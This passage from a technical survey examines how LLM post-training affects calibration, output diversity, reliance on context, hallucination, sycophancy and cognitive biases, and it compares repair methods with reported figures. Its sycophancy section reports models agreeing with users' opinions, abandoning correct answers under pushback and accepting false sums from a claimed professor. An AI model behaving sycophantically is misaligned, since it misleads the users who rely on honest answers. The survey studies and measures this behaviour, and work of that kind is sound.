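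A language model's classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. With Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens, smoothing gives the right token a target of about 0.9 and every other token about 0.0000004. If researchers compare only the four option letters, the confidence that minimises the loss on a memorised question is still almost 1. Smoothing must therefore help less directly, perhaps by discouraging the extreme logits that memorising produces.

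Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned three base models with and without smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The ECE on MMLU changed as follows:

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 → 9.4 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 34.3 → 12.5 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 9.6 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 34.1 → 2.0 |
| OpenHermes | 7.1 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Calibration improved in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. Smoothing clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but it helped the 3-billion and 1-billion versions much less.

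Huang, Lu and Zeng explain this by a limit on how confident a small model with a large vocabulary can be. They prove that the entropy of its predictions can't fall below a value that grows roughly as

$$|V|\, e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, $D$ the size of the model's last hidden state and $\rho$ a limit on the size of its weights and activations. A model that can't become very confident has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove. But with 256,000 tokens, $D = 2048$ and $\rho = 1$, this value is about $6 \times 10^{-15}$, which permits near-certainty. The limit matters only if $\rho$ is well below 1.

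Gemma 2 2B is also small and has a very large vocabulary, yet it gained the most. The paper attributes this to a cap on the model's logits, but a cap should make extreme confidence harder to reach. The weaker effect in small Llama models still lacks a convincing explanation.

In their 2026 multilingual study, Huang and colleagues applied smoothing to the same kinds of tuning data, without adding data in less common languages. On GlobalMMLU, ECE was between 3.2 and 4.6 with smoothing and between 5.3 and 31.7 without it. Smoothing also lowered ECE in all six comparisons on MMLU-ProX, though it stayed above 10 for Mistral and Llama. Average accuracy never dropped by more than 0.2 points. In Yoruba, smoothing reduced the excess confidence that tuning had added.

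These gains show that the targets used in supervised tuning contribute to overconfidence. They don't show whether memorisation or a shift in the data is responsible, since lowering confidence would help in either case. Both studies also stopped after the supervised stage, so the benefit might disappear after DPO.

### Moving the answer to the user's turn

Some overconfidence depends on how the prompt presents an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that instruct models trust an answer more in their own turn than in the user's, also compared calibration in the two positions. The average ECE values for six pairs of models on MMLU were:

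| Confidence measure | Base model | Instruct model, own turn | Instruct model, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 9.6 | 28.8 | 19.0 |
| Percentage | 39.3 | 60.8 | 42.9 |
| Phrase | 34.0 | 50.1 | 24.0 |

To restore calibration, a program starts a new conversation after the model answers, puts the answer in the user's message and asks how confident the model is in it. This requires no training and no known correct answers. When confidence was expressed in phrases, this method made the instruct models better calibrated than their base models. For GPT-5.2, the ECE was 7.7 to 11.3 points lower with the answer in the user's message.

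Part of the gain comes from the scoring. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so anything that lowers confidence in every option improves the score on the three wrong ones. But the advantage remained on three tests where the prompt showed one answer and no options, with average differences in ECE of 6 to 18 points. The wording may also account for some of the gap, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

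The models were less confident in the user's answers than in their own, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly tended to agree with the user. The weights are identical in both conditions, so the extra confidence can't reflect lost knowledge. This comparison provides no evidence about the probabilities of option letters, because researchers read those before the model has given any answer.

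*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* combines a model's predictions from different prompts or solved examples, and reports that this improves calibration, with similar or better accuracy, when labelled data are scarce.

### Using the base model as a guide

If the base model is well calibrated, its confidence could replace known answers when fitting a temperature for the instruct model. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried choosing the temperature that brings the instruct model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This made the instruct model underconfident.

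Questions on which the two models disagree push the fitted temperature too high. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, while the instruct model assigns 0.95 to B. No temperature can put A ahead, so the closest match is 0.50 each, which requires an infinite temperature. The base model's low confidence in B is also a poor target, because post-training often improves accuracy and B may well be right.

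Luo and colleagues therefore used only the questions on which both models choose the same answer. With base probabilities $p_i$ and instruct probabilities $q_i(T)$, they minimised

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{same answer}]\,\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}$$

averaged over unlabelled questions. The average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU was:

| Model | No repair | Guided by base model | Temperature from known answers |
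|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

The method matched labelled temperature scaling, though the labelled version had only a small validation set for each subject. The guide can also be another model's base. Using Gemma 3 12B's base model as the guide cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2 to 7.0. The method's success therefore doesn't prove that it recovers the calibration a model had before post-training.

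Luo and colleagues also tested Tülu versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive training stages on the medical questions. Before recalibration, ECE was 14.9 after supervised tuning, 25.1 after DPO and 25.2 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so DPO clearly worsened calibration and the last stage barely changed it. Without a figure for the base model, we can't tell how much of the initial 14.9 points came from supervised tuning.

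In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) read off the answer each layer would favour. When the base and instruct models agreed on the final answer, their layers behaved alike and only the final confidence was inflated. When they disagreed, they diverged sharply at a middle layer. Some of this contrast is inevitable, since models that end with different answers must diverge somewhere.

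The new method also uses the disagreements, by matching how steadily each model favours its answer after the split. It reduced ECE on MMLU from 10.8 to 2.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7.8 for the earlier method. It still adjusts only a single temperature, so it doesn't change how the model reaches its answers.

For open questions, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, scored the instruct model's answer by the average probability the base model gave its tokens. On TriviaQA, this reduced ECE from 17.3 to 3.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 34.1 to 11.2 for Qwen2.5 7B. A version that needs less compute trains a linear map from the instruct model's last hidden state to the base model's. It reached an ECE of 3.9 for Llama and 13.9 for Qwen. The success of such a simple map suggests that post-training leaves much of the information behind the base model's confidence intact.

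Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended the weights themselves. In its simplest form, the blend is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard, a blend with $\lambda = 0.9$ had about the same accuracy as the instruct model but an ECE of 7.4 rather than 19.8. Mixing in a little of the base model thus removed most of the calibration error, so overconfidence is at least partly separable from the gains from post-training. However, as the base model's share grows, the blend follows instructions less well and produces more toxic output. Picking the best $\lambda$ from test results also makes the gains look larger than they would be on new tasks.

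### More supervised training

Xiao and colleagues repaired preference-trained models by fine-tuning them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other datasets. They tested the models on other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a science test absent from the training data. Each cell gives the ECE on the familiar datasets first and on ARC-Challenge second:

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
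|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 / 12.1 | 11.3 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 / 8.5 | 6.0 / 2.2 | 3.8 / 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 11.6 | 5.4 / 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 9.9 | 6.5 / 4.2 |

Fine-tuning did best on the familiar datasets, but temperature scaling was slightly better on ARC-Challenge for two of the four models. Accuracy rose a little, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of their open-ended answers.

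The paper calls this calibration-aware fine-tuning, but the reported version is ordinary supervised training on answer letters, because adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. The method's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervised training always harms calibration. This success fits the theory that cross-entropy favours calibration on questions like those in the training data.

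Xiao and colleagues also trained a version on the text of the questions, this time with the penalty. The Tülu model's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 83.4%, but its ECE was 9.0 instead of 2.4. They attribute the trade-off to a threshold, the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model of that kind could reach. A model can be calibrated without losing accuracy up to this threshold, but some calibration error is unavoidable above it. Nobody has measured the threshold for a real model. A gain of 21 points from 3,000 questions is surprisingly large, and overlap between training and test questions might explain it better.

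### Training a model to state its confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer equally whether the model was sure or guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.30 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 1 earns −0.40. In general, an honest confidence $p$ earns $p^2$, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and an accurate confidence.

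A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it can favour deliberately wrong answers. An answer with an even chance of being right would score $0.5 + \log 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0.

The team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and also tested it on six other datasets:

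| Model | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The penalty also made stated confidence more informative. On HotpotQA, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% under the ordinary reward. This supports the view that reinforcement learning produces poor confidence estimates because the usual reward does not depend on stated confidence. The remaining error of 21 on other datasets shows that the skill transfers only partly.

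Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences a model states. If a model nearly always states 95%, training rarely gets the chance to reward 30%, even when 30% would score higher. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to shape the range of confidences the model states. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses only supervised training, with a version of the Brier score that is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token nearest its true chance of being right.

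### What each repair requires

| Repair | Known answers | Base model | Training the model | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes, often for each task | No | No | Almost none |
| Label smoothing | Only the instruction data | As the starting point | Yes | None |
| Answer in the user's turn | No | No | No | A second prompt |
| Temperature guided by a base model | No | Yes, or another model's | No | None once fitted |
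| Scoring answers with the base model | No | Yes | No | A run of a second model |
| Blending weights | To choose the blend | Yes | No | None |
| Fine-tuning on test-like questions | About 3,000 | No | Yes | None |
| Reward for stated confidence | 15,000 to 20,000 | No | Yes | A longer answer |

Label smoothing can also use a lot of memory during training, because the loss depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's vocabulary, a standard program needed 28,000 MB of memory to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote one that needs 1,164 MB.

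In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) improve a model's calibration without known answers or a base model by continuing to train it while it is in use. Training on 6% to 26% of the incoming questions cut ECE by 56% to 78% in four small models.

Known answers are still worth collecting where possible. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, scoring Llama 3.1 8B's answers with its base model reduced ECE from 45.3 to 24.6. Fitting a temperature to known answers reduced it to 4.6. The base model's probabilities predicted accuracy poorly on these harder questions, so matching them could not remove the error.

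## Other measured changes in behaviour

Researchers have measured several side effects of tuning besides miscalibration. Tuned models may give less varied answers, rely less on text in the prompt, make more factual errors, agree more with users or show stronger decision biases. Each of these changes has appeared after supervised tuning alone in at least one test. In several cases, though, the effect depends on the training data, or later tests found little change or an improvement.

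### Less varied answers

Variety matters when a program samples a model many times, for example to simulate customers or an epidemic. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draw random values from a known distribution. In one of its 448 problems, the model must draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. In another, it is given the failure rates of six components and must answer how many might fail.

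They put each problem to a model 100 times in separate conversations and compared the answers with 10,000 true draws. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{model}}(x) - F_{\text{true}}(x)\big|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of values at or below $x$. With these sample sizes and the chosen threshold, a model passes if the gap is below about 0.22. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, anything from 48 to 92 heads would pass. Even with this lenient threshold, the best model passed only 33% of the problems.

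For three small models, the researchers also tested the base version, on the 398 problems stated as text or code. The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Each cell gives the base model first and the released instruct model second:

| Model | Passed, 50 answers | Passed, 100 answers | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 35.4% → 31.4% | 16.6% → 13.3% | 0.30 → 0.32 |
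| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% → 5.5% | 11.3% → 2.8% | 0.45 → 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 32.4% → 30.9% | 17.8% → 16.6% | 0.38 → 0.27 |

Abaskohi and colleagues write that the pass rate with 100 answers improved slightly after tuning, but in their detailed results it fell for all three models, and only Llama's fall was large. Ministral passed five fewer problems, which could be due to chance, and its divergence improved. Base models sometimes give impossible values, and tuning makes these errors rarer.

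Llama's token probabilities matched its sampled answers, so the narrowness comes from the probabilities themselves and not from how tokens are sampled.

A model can get better at describing a distribution while getting worse at sampling from it, because only the description has a single right answer. Suppose a base model, asked for the chance of rolling a six, gives "one in six" 60% of the time and the same wrong fraction the other 40%. Asked to roll a die, it gives 3 in 30% of cases, 2 and 4 in 20% each, and the other numbers in 10% each. If post-training squares these probabilities and rescales them, the share of right descriptions rises from 60% to 69%, but the share of threes rises from 30% to 45%, when it should be 17%.

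Judging answers one at a time can't reveal that a model always gives the same plausible value, since any single die roll from 1 to 6 is acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the problems when the test used two answers per problem, but only 5% when it used 100. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't penalise this repetition.

Some models do better when they can see their earlier answers. Asking for ten values at a time raised the pass rate of Nemotron 3 Super from 35% to 52% and that of Olmo 3 7B from 6% to 24%, so these models could evidently produce a better spread than they did when answering separately. Llama 3.2 1B did not benefit. The comparison of base and instruct models did not test descriptions, so it shows only that sampling got worse.

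To find the stage at which variety falls, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)\big)$$

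Here $K = 16$ and sim is the cosine similarity of two answers' vectors. The share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage was:

| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | 93% |

In the Think version, nearly all of the loss of diversity came from supervised tuning on reasoning by only two teacher models. The Instruct version's supervised stage started from the Think version's supervised checkpoint and used data from more sources. Diversity rose during this stage, so supervised tuning can also restore it. DPO then reversed much of this gain.

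RL-Zero's result suggests that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's answers. However, its stories were no better than the base model's, so they may have stayed varied partly because training changed the model little. Stories from the final Think and Instruct versions were 63% less varied than the base model's, but a judge model chose them in over 97% of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety is a loss of wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the Think version in 93%, which leaves fewer different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers alone, and found that 83% of the loss remained on the instruction-following test IFEval but only 38% on the programming test MBPP. The instruct models that Proskurina and colleagues tested also gave less varied explanations than their base models.

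### Supplied text and memorised facts

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning at first makes models more likely to answer from a document they are given, as expected, but that this effect later reverses. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three instruction datasets, using only supervised training, and tested them on passages that contradict what the models had learned in pretraining.

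On passages about fictional world events, Llama 2's rate of answering from the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training on a Tülu mixture, then gradually fell. On another test, which asked for a familiar quotation with a different ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy", the rate rose from 40% to 70% before falling. The peak often came well before the end of the first epoch, while scores on standard benchmarks were still rising, so ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the decline.

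The researchers then changed the training data to find the cause:

- Removing the 5% of Alpaca examples that named countries or capitals did not prevent the fall on questions about capitals. New facts about the test questions were therefore not responsible.
- Keeping only the examples that came with a passage did not prevent it either.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the passage almost eliminated it.

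The harmful examples were thus those whose passage repeats what the model already knows. A model can only learn from the passage which instrument an unknown person called Emmy played, but it may know from pretraining that Einstein played the violin.

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a transformer that has one layer. Given a passage token $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$ (such as "capital"), its scores for the next token are

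$$z = \sigma_c\, v(c) + \sigma_s\, v(s) + \sigma_r\, v(r)$$

where $v$ is what each token contributes to the scores and the attention weights $\sigma$ add up to 1. At first, examples like Emmy's have the highest loss, so training raises $\sigma_c$, the attention to the passage. Once the loss on these has fallen, examples like Einstein's dominate. The model can lower their loss further by using its memory, so training shifts attention back to the subject.

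The proof covers only the first steps of training on simplified data with a suitably chosen learning rate. It shows that the reversal can happen this way. The filtering experiments are better evidence that it does in real models.

One attempted repair was to add examples with false passages, equal to 10% of the Alpaca dataset. This made the model follow altered biographies more often, but it did not help with altered quotations, and accuracy on the reading test SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%.

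Supervised tuning can also increase reliance on supplied text if the training data require it. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on the same instructions with or without supporting passages. Training with passages raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average when the test included passages. On a test whose passages contradict known facts, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 60.7% to 72.3%. The models trained with passages did worse when they had to answer from memory, but general benchmark scores hardly changed (68.4 against 68.2).

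Whether greater reliance on the supplied text counts as an improvement depends on the test. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 models with more context helped when the supplied text supported the right answer and generally hurt when the text contradicted it. Following a false passage was a failure in this test but a success in the one Goyal and colleagues used.

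Results from released models are consistent with a decline in reliance on the prompt's text, but they can't show which training stage caused it. Pandere and colleagues found that instruct models followed false statements in the prompt far less often than their base models did. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most instruct models did so less reliably than their base models when the prompt used the chat template. Without the template, their errors fell sharply, and some beat their base models. Llama 2 13B Chat could still find the sentence, but the template made it do so less reliably. It recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

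### Training on facts the model did not know

If a training answer contains a fact that the base model lacks, the model may learn to make claims that its pretraining doesn't support. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They sampled 170 answers to each factual question across ten prompts, and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was right.

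They then fine-tuned the model on question–answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts. One set of models stopped when accuracy on separate development questions was highest, after 5 to 10 epochs, and the other continued for 50 epochs. Each cell gives accuracy at the early stop and after 50 epochs:

| Facts in the training data | All test questions | Test questions the base model always answered correctly |
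|---|---|---|
| Always recalled by the base model | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model got almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before wrong. The loss was small when it trained on a natural mixture of known and unknown facts. Training on facts that the model only sometimes recalled worked best, which suggests that this practice helps it use uncertain knowledge.

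The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stop, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. They did harm once the model had learned them. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relation as

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set that are known and unknown facts the model has learned. If half the data are unknown, learning only the known half predicts an accuracy of 40.6%, and learning everything predicts 36.4%.

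The study isolates supervised training, but it uses short factual questions instead of varied instructions and trains for 50 epochs, far more than is normal for instruction tuning. It also counts every wrong answer as a hallucination and does not measure confidence. It therefore supports a link between training on new facts and factual errors, but doesn't show that such training makes a model overconfident.

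Later work supports the link and suggests how it arises. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses given to unfamiliar examples in their training data. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of its answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model could then give a newly learned name in reply to the wrong question.

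### Agreement with users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The early evidence that instruction tuning increases it came from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned on a task collection. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models on questions about politics, philosophy and language research, using prompts that described a user and the user's opinion. Flan-PaLM 8B gave the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model, and tuning increased agreement at every size. Flan-PaLM had no preference training, so supervised tuning was enough to cause the increase. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training data never taught the model to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

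Flan-PaLM was also tested on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every version except the smallest rejected nearly all of these sums, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with them. This is sycophancy on a question with a clear answer, but the results cover only tuned models, so they can't show that tuning caused it.

Sycophancy fell after further supervised training on generated examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. After 1,000 steps on a mixture containing these examples, the models matched users' opinions up to 10.0% less often. The larger models rejected almost all the false sums, but the smallest began to accept every sum. ChatGPT and Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, so even in 2023 the Flan-PaLM result did not hold for every released assistant.

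Researchers have since tested checkpoints from each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how often models agreed with a user's opinion and how often they abandoned a right answer when the user objected. The values run from the base model through supervised tuning and preference training to the final release:

| Model | Agrees with the user's opinion | Abandons a right answer |
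|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% → 92% → 92% → 92% | 66% → 53% → 48% → 43% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 72% → 80% → 82% → 94% | 78% → 61% → 64% → 68% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72% → 85% → 92% → 94% | 59% → 51% → 45% → 46% |

Supervised tuning made all three models agree more with users' opinions, as it had Flan-PaLM. It also made all three better at keeping a correct answer under pressure to change it. In a test on personal advice, flattering or evasive answers rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised tuning and changed little afterwards.

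Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the supervised models' scores were already at least 92% of the preference-trained models' scores. But that ratio includes agreement inherited from the base model. On the opinion test, the base version of Olmo 3 already scored 88% as high as the model did after DPO. The changes between stages are more informative. For Olmo 3, the largest increase on this test came during reinforcement learning.

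*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training with DPO can pass on sycophancy when a more sycophantic model writes the preferred answers, even if the examples seem neutral.

Other studies disagree about when in training sycophancy begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites some findings that trace it to pretraining, some to instruction tuning and some to preference training. In one of the cited studies, the writer nostalgebraist reran an earlier opinion test and found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

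The paper also notes that a released model may change its answers less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. Overconfidence could produce this result. Suppose a user's objection multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by five. A model that initially assigned a probability of 0.70 to the right answer and 0.30 to the wrong one would now favour the wrong answer, at odds of about 2 to 1. A model that started at 0.95 and 0.05 would still favour the right one. Part of the improvement under pressure may therefore come from higher confidence rather than greater independence.

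### Human-like decision biases

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested models for three biases known from psychology:

- the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between two others
- the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average
- belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows

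The biases were stronger in tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only Flan-T5 is a clear case of supervised tuning alone.

Later experiments suggest that instruction tuning plays a smaller role in a model's biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports experiments that swapped instruction datasets between base models and repeated the training with different random seeds. Models tuned from the same base had similar biases whichever dataset was used, but models that shared only a dataset did not. This is compatible with the increase that Itzhak and colleagues found if pretraining determines which biases a model has and tuning changes how strongly they show. Part of that increase may come from tuned models answering the question asked, since a base model that often misreads the question can't show a consistent bias.
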